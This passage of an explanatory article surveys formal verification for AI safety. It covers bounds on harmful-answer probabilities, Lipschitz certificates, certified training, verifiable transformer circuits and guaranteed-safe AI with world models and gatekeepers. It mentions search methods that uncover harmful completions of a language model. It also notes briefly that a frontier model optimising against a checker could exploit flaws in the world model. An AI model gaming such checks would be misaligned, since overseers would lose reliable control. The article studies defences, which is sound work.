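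Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which has about three billion parameters. They compared it with ordinary sampling, using 1,000 generated tokens for each method. Sampling never produced a harmful answer. The figures below are for a temperature of 1 (a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is), with the model restricted to its ten most probable tokens at each step:

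| Model | Request | Sound lower bound | Upper bound from sampling (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | 2.3 × 10^−14 | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 4.3 × 10^−7 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 7.9 × 10^−10 | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | How to rob a bank | 1.8 × 10^−8 | 0.102 |

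For the bomb request, the true probability could be anywhere between about one in 2.4 million and one in 19. The method still found behaviour that sampling would almost never reveal. In one experiment, the meaningless token "IAA" was always among the ten most probable tokens, even though its own probability was very low, and once the model had produced it, a harmful answer followed.

These bounds can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. A bound of zero, which Phi-4 had at a temperature of 0.2, only means that the search found nothing. A very small positive bound also tells us little if the model samples from all its tokens, since it can then in principle produce any text. Restricting the model to ten tokens can rule some answers out, so even a tiny positive bound then shows that an answer is still possible, though a probability of 2 × 10^−14 hardly matters in practice.

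In principle, the same tree could also provide a sound upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer, by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless answers and subtracting the total from one. But there are too many harmless answers to add up. If each token in a 128-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1.4 in a million. Covering 90% of the total probability would take roughly 650,000 such answers, and real answers are usually less predictable.

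The bounds also depend on the judge. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, even if the rest of it was useless. The method also assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever text follows. This holds when the judge only checks for listed terms, but a human judge might change their mind if a later sentence showed that the text was a warning.

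### Statistical certificates

Sampling can support a claim of safety, with a stated confidence instead of certainty. Suppose a tester draws n answers to the same prompt and none is harmful. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals, then gives an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer of

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. With 1,000 harmless answers, the limit is about 0.37%. To get it down to one in a million, the tester would need about 3.7 million harmless answers in a row. The limits in the table are so loose because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 to 70 answers.

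The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula, so this method works for a frontier model as well as for a small one. It can be used without the weights, but the answers must be independent and come from the same distribution as the answers users will get. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' examples, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced no harmful answers, while the same model and prompt produced four at a temperature of 1, so a certificate for the first setting would not have applied to the second.

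The prompt has to stay the same, too. A tester could instead sample prompts from a realistic collection and certify the average rate of harm, but an attacker does not pick prompts at random. Even for honest users, the certified rate may be too high. A limit of one in a million still allows ten harmful answers on average if people send a prompt ten million times.

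## Can a network be built or rewritten so that it is easier to verify?

Developers who want proofs can change the network instead of the verifier. Some restrict the architecture so that computing a bound takes very little computation, and others train the network so that ordinary verifiers get tight bounds. Researchers also work on models that are already trained, either replacing parts with simpler ones or using an explanation of how the model works to shorten the proof.

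### A certificate from the top two scores

A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. Distance here usually means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a 1-Lipschitz classifier, a robustness certificate follows in four steps:

1. Let s1 and s2 be the two highest scores for some photograph.
2. If the photograph moves by a distance r, the whole list of scores moves by at most r.
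3. The gap s1 − s2 shrinks fastest when s1 falls and s2 rises by r/√2 each, so it shrinks by at most √2·r.
4. The label therefore cannot change as long as r is less than (s1 − s2)/√2.

A gap of 0.5, for example, certifies that no change within a distance of about 0.35 can alter the classification. For a K-Lipschitz classifier, that distance is K times smaller. The calculation takes one run of the network and doesn't require a search or splitting unstable neurons.

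Finding a small K is the hard part. The simplest method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. In the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the first layer stretches every distance by √2, the ReLUs never increase a distance, and the final sum stretches distances by at most √2, so K = 2. Since y is 0 at the centre of the square and no point in the square is more than √2 from the centre, y is at most 2√2, or about 2.83. This bound is tighter than CROWN's 3 but does not prove y ≤ 2.5.

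In deep networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance. Each has a constant of exactly 1, so their product is also 1 however many the network contains.

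In *LipNeXt* (ICLR 2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson built image classifiers with up to two billion parameters from such matrices. Their training method keeps each matrix orthogonal as it is updated, apart from small numerical errors that are corrected after every pass through the data. To combine information from different parts of an image, the network shifts some of its numbers sideways, up or down by one position. They prove that, for one channel and with wrap-around edges, such shifts (with or without a change of sign) are the only convolutions that preserve all distances. They left out attention because it has no simple Lipschitz bound.

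They trained separate two-billion-parameter models for two radii on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Radius | Correct label | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two models have about 14 times as many parameters as VGG-16, but the radii are small. A distance of 36/255 allows one input value to change by 36 steps of 1/255, or 1,296 values to change by one step each. Changing all 150,528 values of a VGG-16 input by one step moves it a distance of about 388/255, which exceeds even the larger radius.

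Larger models did better. On a 400-category subset with a radius of 1, certified accuracy (the share of photographs that are both correctly classified and certified) rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the layers became four times as wide. Other factors also mattered. At the smaller radius, an earlier network, BRONet, had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters. It was trained with extra computer-generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

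### Why the certificate does not cover harmful behaviour

The certificate is just as valid when the label is wrong, because it compares a network's answer at one point with its answers nearby, and its derivation doesn't use the correct answer. A harmful reply from a language model could therefore be certified as easily as a harmless one.

Distance between inputs is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Lipschitz bounds apply to the numbers that represent a text, not to the text itself. Adding the word "not" to an instruction is a small edit, but it should often reverse the answer. They also argue that a Lipschitz bound on the whole model prevents attention from focusing sharply on one token, which many tasks require.

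### Transformers with Lipschitz limits

Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. Similarly, the function x² has no Lipschitz constant because its slope, 2x, grows without limit. Researchers have replaced the product with a squared distance, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the resulting bound still depends on the length of the text. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports no known transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier.

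In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance language models lose when their Lipschitz bounds are enforced. They first had to change the residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. Even if each block is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can double the distance between two inputs, so 100 blocks could multiply it by 2^100. They therefore replaced the sum with a weighted average. They also scaled down the attention scores, removed layer normalisation and limited the size of every weight matrix throughout training.

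A 10-Lipschitz model with 145 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues could match the ordinary model only by training on four times as much text and loosening the limits on the weights, which raised the Lipschitz bound to 10^264. With that bound, a gap of 10 between the top two scores would guarantee the same prediction only for input changes of up to about 10^−263.

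That model's true sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. A better way of calculating the bound might therefore recover some of the loss. A much smaller transformer, with two million parameters and trained on Shakespeare, had a bound below 2. It predicted text better than a public reference model, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the reference may not have been well tuned.

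Theory also gives a reason not to dismiss these models. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) prove in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that a class of transformers with built-in Lipschitz limits can approximate any function in a certain Lipschitz-constrained family. But the theorem doesn't show whether good language modelling belongs to such a family, or whether training would find the right weights.

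### Training for tight bounds

Certified training keeps the usual kind of architecture and minimises a proven bound on the network's worst-case error. Current methods compute that bound by interval propagation, which usually gives better results than tighter methods such as CROWN. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to interval bounds being smoother to optimise.

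Recent methods mix two losses, for example

α·(loss from the proven bound) + (1 − α)·(loss on an attacked image).

With α near 1 the network is easy to verify but inaccurate, and with α at 0 this is ordinary adversarial training. De Palma adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose internal features the new network learns to imitate. The table compares the two:

| Photographs, allowed change per value | Certified training: correct | Correct and proved | Teacher: correct | Correct and proved (first 500) |
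|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 88.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.2% | 35.1% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.9% | 27.6% | 47.2% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 40.3% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops by about 7 percentage points for the small change and 23 for the large one. For the small change, the best network in the 2026 competition report did slightly better than De Palma's on both measures.

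Certified training does not seem to make these networks more robust than their teachers. On CIFAR-10 with the small change, the teacher withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.3% of photographs and the student on 70.7%. The teacher may well be more robust, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about it.

Progress has also been slower than the published results suggest. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned older methods as carefully as newer ones. Plain interval training then reached a certified accuracy of 35.4% for the larger change on CIFAR-10, about the same as De Palma's method. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test photographs, which inflates the results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate photographs, their results got worse.

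Verification after training still takes a long time. For the small change, checking the best networks from two methods took 1,311 and 1,585 hours. Reducing the time limit per photograph from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut this to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks came out best.

### Replacing part of a trained model

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a May paper revised in July, tries to make one behaviour of a language model simple enough to prove. The behaviour is closing a quotation: given a text with an open quotation mark, the model must choose between a single and a double mark. Somani started with a variant of GPT-2 small and changed it in several steps:

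1. The variant already used sparsemax instead of softmax and a ReLU-like activation function, both of which consist of straight pieces.
2. Further training removed all 25 layer normalisations, with almost no loss in text prediction.
3. A short program replaced the query-key calculation in selected attention heads. It decides which tokens to read from their identity and position alone.
4. A final round of training adjusted only how those heads pass on what they read. All other weights stayed frozen.

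The freezing was necessary because, when Somani trained the whole model, it learned to do the task without the programs, so removing them did not change its answers.

The resulting circuit has three connections, which lead from the token representations through the first feed-forward block and one program head to the output. Somani verified four properties of it on 1,280 fixed prompts:

- It always chooses the same mark as a simple reference program.
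- Changes to irrelevant content do not affect its choice.
- Each connection matters, because removing it changes the choice on 640 of the prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal representation changes by up to 0.01.

The checks took 66.61 seconds in total. The proof of the last property is much like the Lipschitz certificate, since it compares the gap between two scores with the most that the change could reduce it. The last property also covers infinitely many internal states, whereas running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts could have established the first.

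The changes modestly reduced the model's language ability. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 24.67 to 25.57 in the last two steps. An ordinary GPT-2 that Somani trained on the same data had a perplexity of about 23.

Somani stresses that the proof applies to the modified model's circuit, not to the original model. It covers that circuit only with the rest of the modified model switched off. The rest of the model can do most of the task by itself, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both program heads removed. The solver found a counterexample outside those prompts.

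The method also did not carry over easily to a nearly identical task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. Small circuits got 247 and 255 answers right out of 256 in two tests. But the only circuit that made no errors on a fresh test used all 144 attention heads in the model, and Somani did not verify it.

### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Compact proofs leave the model unchanged. Researchers work out how the weights produce the answers, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, then use that explanation to avoid checking every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this on 151 tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer has one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, and was trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

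The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore consider the largest number, the last number and one other, instead of all 16.8 million four-number sequences. The proof has to assume the worst case for everything this explanation leaves out.

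| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every possible sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The proofs give lower bounds on average accuracy over all possible sequences, so unlike local robustness they cover the whole input set, but they do not identify which answers are wrong.

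The shortest proofs lose so much proved accuracy because the explanation is incomplete, and the part of the weights it leaves out looks like random noise. The noise's actual effect is tiny, but the proof cannot rule out that all of it adds up in the same harmful direction. For one of the shorter proofs, a cruder way of bounding the noise reduced the proved accuracy from 63.3% to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as noise passes through more components, just as bound propagation loses precision with depth.

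*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. An accurate and simple explanation should give a short proof with a tight bound. This use does not require proving anything about a frontier model.

### Turning transformers into automata or programs

Another idea is to translate a transformer into a form that existing tools can analyse. Agarwal and colleagues describe how to translate a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that assigns each text a number by multiplying weights as it moves between states. They first rewrite attention as a running calculation over the tokens. They then build a table of the model's outputs for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length, and compress the table into an automaton.

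The table would be too large for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, beginnings and endings of just two tokens each give 10^20 entries. Compressing the table introduces errors, so a property of the automaton may not hold exactly for the transformer. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether an automaton matches a model's outputs closely enough, which gives confidence but not proof.

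*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program consists mostly of counting rules. For example, a program that recognises balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets as it reads the text, and accepts the text if the totals match and the closing brackets never outnumbered the opening ones.

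Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into a form that an existing verification tool can check for texts of any length. In one experiment, the software tried to find a smaller program and prove it equivalent to a given one. It succeeded on 15 of 18 simple formal languages within 300 seconds each.

The software learns these programs from labelled examples rather than from a transformer's weights, so the proofs apply to the programs and not to any trained network. Jiang and colleagues know of no method for extracting a C-RASP program from a trained transformer.

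### Could AI make this work at frontier scale?

Much of the work in Somani's and Gross's projects went into finding circuits, programs, explanations and proof strategies. Checking the results took far less effort. AI systems suit this kind of search because a trusted checker rejects their mistakes. An AI model has already written Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition. Many AI agents could plausibly search for thousands of circuits at once.

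More labour would not remove all the obstacles, however. Closing a bracket is nearly the same task as closing a quotation, yet the bracket circuit needed every attention head, so the difficulty came from how the model does the calculation. If much of a frontier model's calculation is spread out in this way, a short explanation may not exist. Verifying a thousand circuits would also not verify the whole model, because the unverified parts could still change the output. There is also no obvious reference program for harmful advice, as there is for quotation marks.

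Researchers might find architectures that lose less ability under Lipschitz limits, and the small Shakespeare model is a hint that they could exist. But at 145 million parameters, the limit cut the model's accuracy by almost half, which a company competing on ability would be unlikely to accept. Certified training faces a similar objection, and its results so far are for small image classifiers. These methods look more promising for small components with narrow tasks than for a whole frontier model.

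### Weights and control of training

| Method | Control of training? | Weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz architecture | Yes, from the start | Yes, to check the bound |
| Certified training | Yes | Yes, for the proof |
| Replacing parts with programs | Yes, at least further training | Yes, to read and modify |
| Compact proofs | No | Yes, to read |
| Weighted automata | No | No, but a numerical output for every text in the table |
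| C-RASP programs | No | No, only labelled examples |

Somani also controlled the original training, to use sparsemax. Ordinary softmax models might also work, because the proof never has to include the frozen part of the model, but Somani has not tested this.

Unlike most certificates, a Lipschitz certificate could be calculated by outsiders through an API that returns the model's scores. They would have to trust the developer's value for the Lipschitz constant K unless they could inspect the weights.

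## Why do guaranteed-safe AI proposals check outputs against a world model?

Even a complete proof about a frontier model's weights would only relate the model's inputs to its outputs. Whether an output causes harm depends on what happens next. The command "open breaker 12" might prevent a blackout on one day and cause one on another. Guaranteed-safe AI proposals therefore add a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Most use it to check the actions a frontier model proposes, without proving anything about that model's weights.

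### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed-safe system by four parts:

- A policy, π, chooses actions on the basis of past observations and actions. It can be a neural network, an ordinary program or a combination of the two.
- A world model, m, takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns what could happen next, with probabilities.
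- A safety specification, ψ, turns a policy and a world model into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a power line overloads within the next hour.
- A verifier computes or estimates this number.

The system qualifies if the result lies in an acceptable range. A typical claim would be

ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.000001.

Sometimes nobody knows the right probabilities. A grid operator may trust a forecast that gives a 20% chance of cloud, but have no idea how likely a factory is to start up its furnaces early. The world model can then return a set of probability distributions, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds under every one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be a very advanced AI.

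They also rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised to standardised and randomised |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures, which at level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much it has not yet covered |
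| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count levels 8 to 10 as strong. But their definition also admits guarantees that become reliable only as computation grows without limit, so a system can qualify as "guaranteed safe" with much less than a proof. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, aims for levels 7 to 9.

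World models and specifications have their own scales. On the world model scale, a trained black-box simulator is level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics is level 4. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another, because even a level 10 proof about a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator.

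The verifier proves that a policy, a system or a single output meets the specification in the world model, but not that the world model matches reality.

The definition allows for verifying a neural network, since the policy can be one. Dalrymple plans to turn a frontier model into a specialised network that is easier to verify, for example by pruning or distilling it, and then to prove that this network is safe. By contrast, in *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect that powerful verified systems will mostly not be neural networks. They want AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann (2025), who also worked on the 2024 paper, allows small neural networks as parts of the world model, but says the approach does not seek guarantees about large AI models.

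### Reasons to leave the weights unproved

Guaranteed-safe AI proposals check outputs against a world model partly because proofs about networks as large as frontier models are out of reach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees, but does not see this as an objection to the proposals, because their proofs are about the model's outputs rather than its weights. Other reasons for checking outputs would still apply if verifiers were much faster.

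A specification that mentions only inputs and outputs can express local robustness, but Dalrymple points out that it cannot express any physical kind of safety. For a power grid, the natural safety condition is that no line carries more than its limit. To check whether a command meets that condition, the verifier needs equations for how power flows.

No one has managed to write "harmless" as a condition on tokens either. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point for defining harm. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. To apply this to a chatbot's answer, someone would have to assign a value to every outcome, choose the default, and model what the reader would have done after every other possible answer. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful,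 but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the weights.

A third reason is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can take an enormous search. But Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that has only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. An untrusted frontier model can do the searching, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Some true properties may have no short proof, but if a plan is hard to prove safe, the model can propose another one, whereas a verifier of a finished network has to work with the weights it is given.

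The world model may also be simpler than the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess with a program that plays chess well. The rules are short enough to learn in an afternoon, while the skill of a strong neural chess program is spread over millions of weights. A proof that a move is legal needs only the rules. They add that whether the same holds in other domains is an empirical question, and in many it may not. The rules of chess are also complete and certain, unlike any model of an economy.

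Finally, a proof about a single output has to cover less than a proof about everything a model might do. For example, a proof about a plan for the next five minutes only has to cover what could happen in those five minutes, after which the system needs a new proof or has to switch to a safe mode. The world model and specification can also stay in use when a better frontier model replaces the old one, whereas a proof about the old model's weights would not apply to the new one.

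### From a proposal to an action

Dalrymple lists real-time power dispatch among the possible applications. The following grid is invented and far simpler than a real one, but it shows how the parts fit together. Two towns use d1 and d2 megawatts. A power line that must not carry more than 80 megawatts carries

0.6·d1 + 0.4·d2 − b,

where b is the power supplied by a nearby battery. The world model consists of this formula and three limits for the next five minutes: d1 ≤ 100, d2 ≤ 100 and d1 + d2 ≤ 160. The joint limit reflects the operator's experience that the two towns never peak together. The specification is that the line stays within 80 megawatts for all demands that the world model allows.

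1. A frontier model reads the forecasts and prices, and proposes b = 5.
2. It attaches a proof certificate, which here consists of two numbers, 0.4 and 0.2.
3. A small checker multiplies the joint limit by 0.4 and the limit on d1 by 0.2, and adds the results. This gives 0.6·d1 + 0.4·d2 ≤ 64 + 20 = 84. With 5 megawatts from the battery, the line carries at most 79.
4. The gatekeeper, which controls access to the battery, accepts the plan and sends the command.

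If the model had proposed b = 3, no valid certificate would exist, because demands of 100 and 60 would put 81 megawatts on the line. The gatekeeper would reject the plan and use a fallback, say b = 25. With both towns at 100 megawatts, the fallback keeps the line at 75, so it is safe even without the joint limit. But it drains the battery five times as fast as the plan the model actually proposed. Dalrymple wants backup policies to give up performance in this way for safety in a wider range of conditions.

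The checker needs only a few multiplications and additions, and the check doesn't depend on how the frontier model found its numbers. On a real grid, the model would have to find numbers like these for thousands of lines. The equations for alternating current are also nonlinear, so the certificates would be more complicated.

Suppose the towns do peak together, at 95 and 80 megawatts. The approved plan then puts 84 megawatts on the line and overloads it, even though every step of the proof was correct. To prevent this, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs. A monitor that detected total demand approaching 160 megawatts could switch to the fallback, which would put only 64 megawatts on the line.

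The switch to the fallback has to come early enough, and the fallback must still be available. A plan could meet the specification for five minutes and leave the battery empty. Ammann describes a design for this problem, called black-box simplex, in which an advanced controller may act only while the system remains in a state from which a simpler, trusted controller can recover. The verifier then has to check only a couple of steps ahead. In the grid example, the specification would also have to require enough charge to run the fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching everything off is not always safe, for example when a self-driving car is moving.

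The same arrangement can work for software. In another of their examples, a language model translates a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to have no vulnerabilities of certain kinds. The world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. If the proof fails, the owner can keep running the old program. This is an easier case than a grid because most of what matters is inside the computer.

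### Small neural controllers

Sometimes a network has to act directly, because a controller that reacts ten times a second cannot wait for a frontier model to write a proof. Researchers can then verify the network and the world model together, and an annual competition tracks their progress. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. In most of the benchmarks, a neural network controls a vehicle or machine described by differential equations.

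The tools work in rounds. For the quadrotor drone, a round goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the set of all positions and speeds that the drone might have.
2. Bound the network's commands for that set, with CROWN or a similar method.
3. Use the equations of flight to enclose every state that the drone could reach in the next tenth of a second.
4. Take the result as the new starting set, and repeat.

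Five seconds of flight take 50 rounds, and any looseness in one round carries over to the next.

| System | Network | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind another car | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Keeps a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | Four tools proved it in 0.1–3.2 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 3 layers of 64 | Reaches a set height within 5 s and stays near it | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
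| Robot, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | Avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal in 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 135 s and 412 s |
| Robot, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | Same | Four tools proved it in 2–33 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 inputs, 6 outputs | Stays within set limits for 2 s | Three tools found violations |
| Docking spacecraft | 2 layers of 256 | Obeys a speed limit for 40 s | Undecided |

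None of the networks has more than about 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, which is small even compared with many of the networks in VNN-COMP. Small networks can still be hard to verify. The docking spacecraft has four state variables and simple equations, and simulated runs look stable, but the sets that one tool computed grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. In another benchmark, a network balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so it acts 500 times in ten seconds. Only one tool verified it, and only after shrinking the range of each starting value to 40% of its original size.

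The third tool to attempt the drone problem, JuliaReach, could prove the property only for a starting region one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume. As with image classifiers, training affects how hard a network is to verify. One tool, CORA, needed 412 seconds to verify the ordinary robot controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained for robustness.

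Two other benchmarks show how much a result depends on the world model. In one, a network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot can choose from several accelerations. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that no near-collision would occur if the pilot always picks the middle option, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst. In the other benchmark, a network steadies a pendulum. Three tools modeled the controller as acting every 0.05 seconds and proved it safe. The fourth, immrax, can model only a controller that acts continuously, and it found a violation.

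The set of proved and disproved properties has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some benchmarks. At this pace, verifying frontier-size controllers looks very distant. A gatekeeper that checks finished plans avoids this problem, but a fixed plan cannot adapt to unexpected events until the next check.

### When the world model is wrong

The most common objection is that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had proved that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the 2024 framework only moves the problem to the world model, which someone still has to show is accurate enough.

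Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. A cautious world model therefore works like a relaxation of a ReLU, which encloses the true function without matching it. We can prove that two straight lines enclose a ReLU because the function is known. The claim that three limits enclose the demand of two towns can't be proved in the same way, because it rests on measurements and scientific understanding.

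Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for the remaining doubt. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the world model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, whatever happened before. It is then right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and at all n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

The proof applies whenever the model is right throughout, so the system meets its specification with at least this probability. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 0.90. Even if errors tend to occur together, adding up the risks gives nearly the same figure, 1 − 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.90.

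So a model that is right 99.99% of the time supports only a 90% guarantee over 1,000 steps. If the grid operator approves a plan every five minutes, 1,000 steps take three and a half days. To get the same 90% guarantee for a year, or about 105,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in a million.

Measuring such a small error rate takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that ε is at most one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 steps without an error, or 104 days, because a run that long would have only about a 5% chance of being error-free if the true rate were one in 10,000. For one in a million, it would take more than 28 years. Well-understood physics can replace some of this evidence, and many errors in a cautious model would do no harm. But the calculation assumes that the future resembles the past, and a frontier model that searches hard for plans that pass the check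 may find the very situations where the world model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could only be dangerous if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is not very reassuring, because an accurate model could exist somewhere in the AI's weights without people being able to write it down and audit it. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

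The dispute is partly about how much the advocates promise. Dickson reads them as claiming failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe objects that the 2024 framework requires only a quantifiable probability of harm, and the framework's text supports this. But Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle, and rely on the fact that no AI can do what is provably impossible. Dickson's criticism is fair when applied to their version, because a proof that something is impossible is only as good as its model of the physical world.

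Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's post, supports monitoring systems while they run, but says monitoring is pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. That seems wrong when the guarantee depends on conditions. In the grid example, the monitor checks the joint limit on demand, which the proof assumes but cannot establish. His description of the proposals as "vaporware" is better supported, since there was no convincing demonstration in early 2025. A commenter replied that the research was still young and that many funded projects would test it.

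### Writing the specification

A proof also does little good if the specification leaves out something important. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that substitutes for "harm" may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a capable AI optimises against them. For example, a specification that only limits the load on power lines would allow a plan that cuts off power to a hospital.

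Ammann suggests specifying only the states a system must avoid, rather than everything people value, and stating the goals separately. Sometimes the whole system is easier to specify than its parts. For example, a rule that a car must keep a certain distance from people is easy to write, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like. AI can help find gaps in a draft specification by producing surprising plans that satisfy it. Outsiders can also read a written specification and object to it, which is harder with preferences that training has built into the weights.

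A narrower specification is easier to verify, but the proof covers less, as an example from DNA synthesis shows. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro imagined AI that would design only molecules "provably safe for humans", and synthesis machines that would not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, also commenting on Ammann's post, later explained that they meant a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board. The gatekeeper would only have to prove that a requested sequence is on the list, which is clearly feasible in software and could stop an AI from ordering a dangerous sequence. But the proof would no longer cover the biology, so the board would have to judge which sequences are safe.

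Ammann defends a more ambitious version, which would reject any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells. It would deliberately reject some useful gene therapies too. Ammann admits that this version is beyond current capabilities.

Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs, and models have since become very good at it. He doubted that it would help as much with world models and specifications, which he considers harder. A proof checker can reject a mistaken proof, but no program can check whether a specification leaves out something important, such as a hospital.

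### Advice and other open-ended tasks

Ammann largely concedes that guaranteed-safe AI is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. The approach suits domains with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

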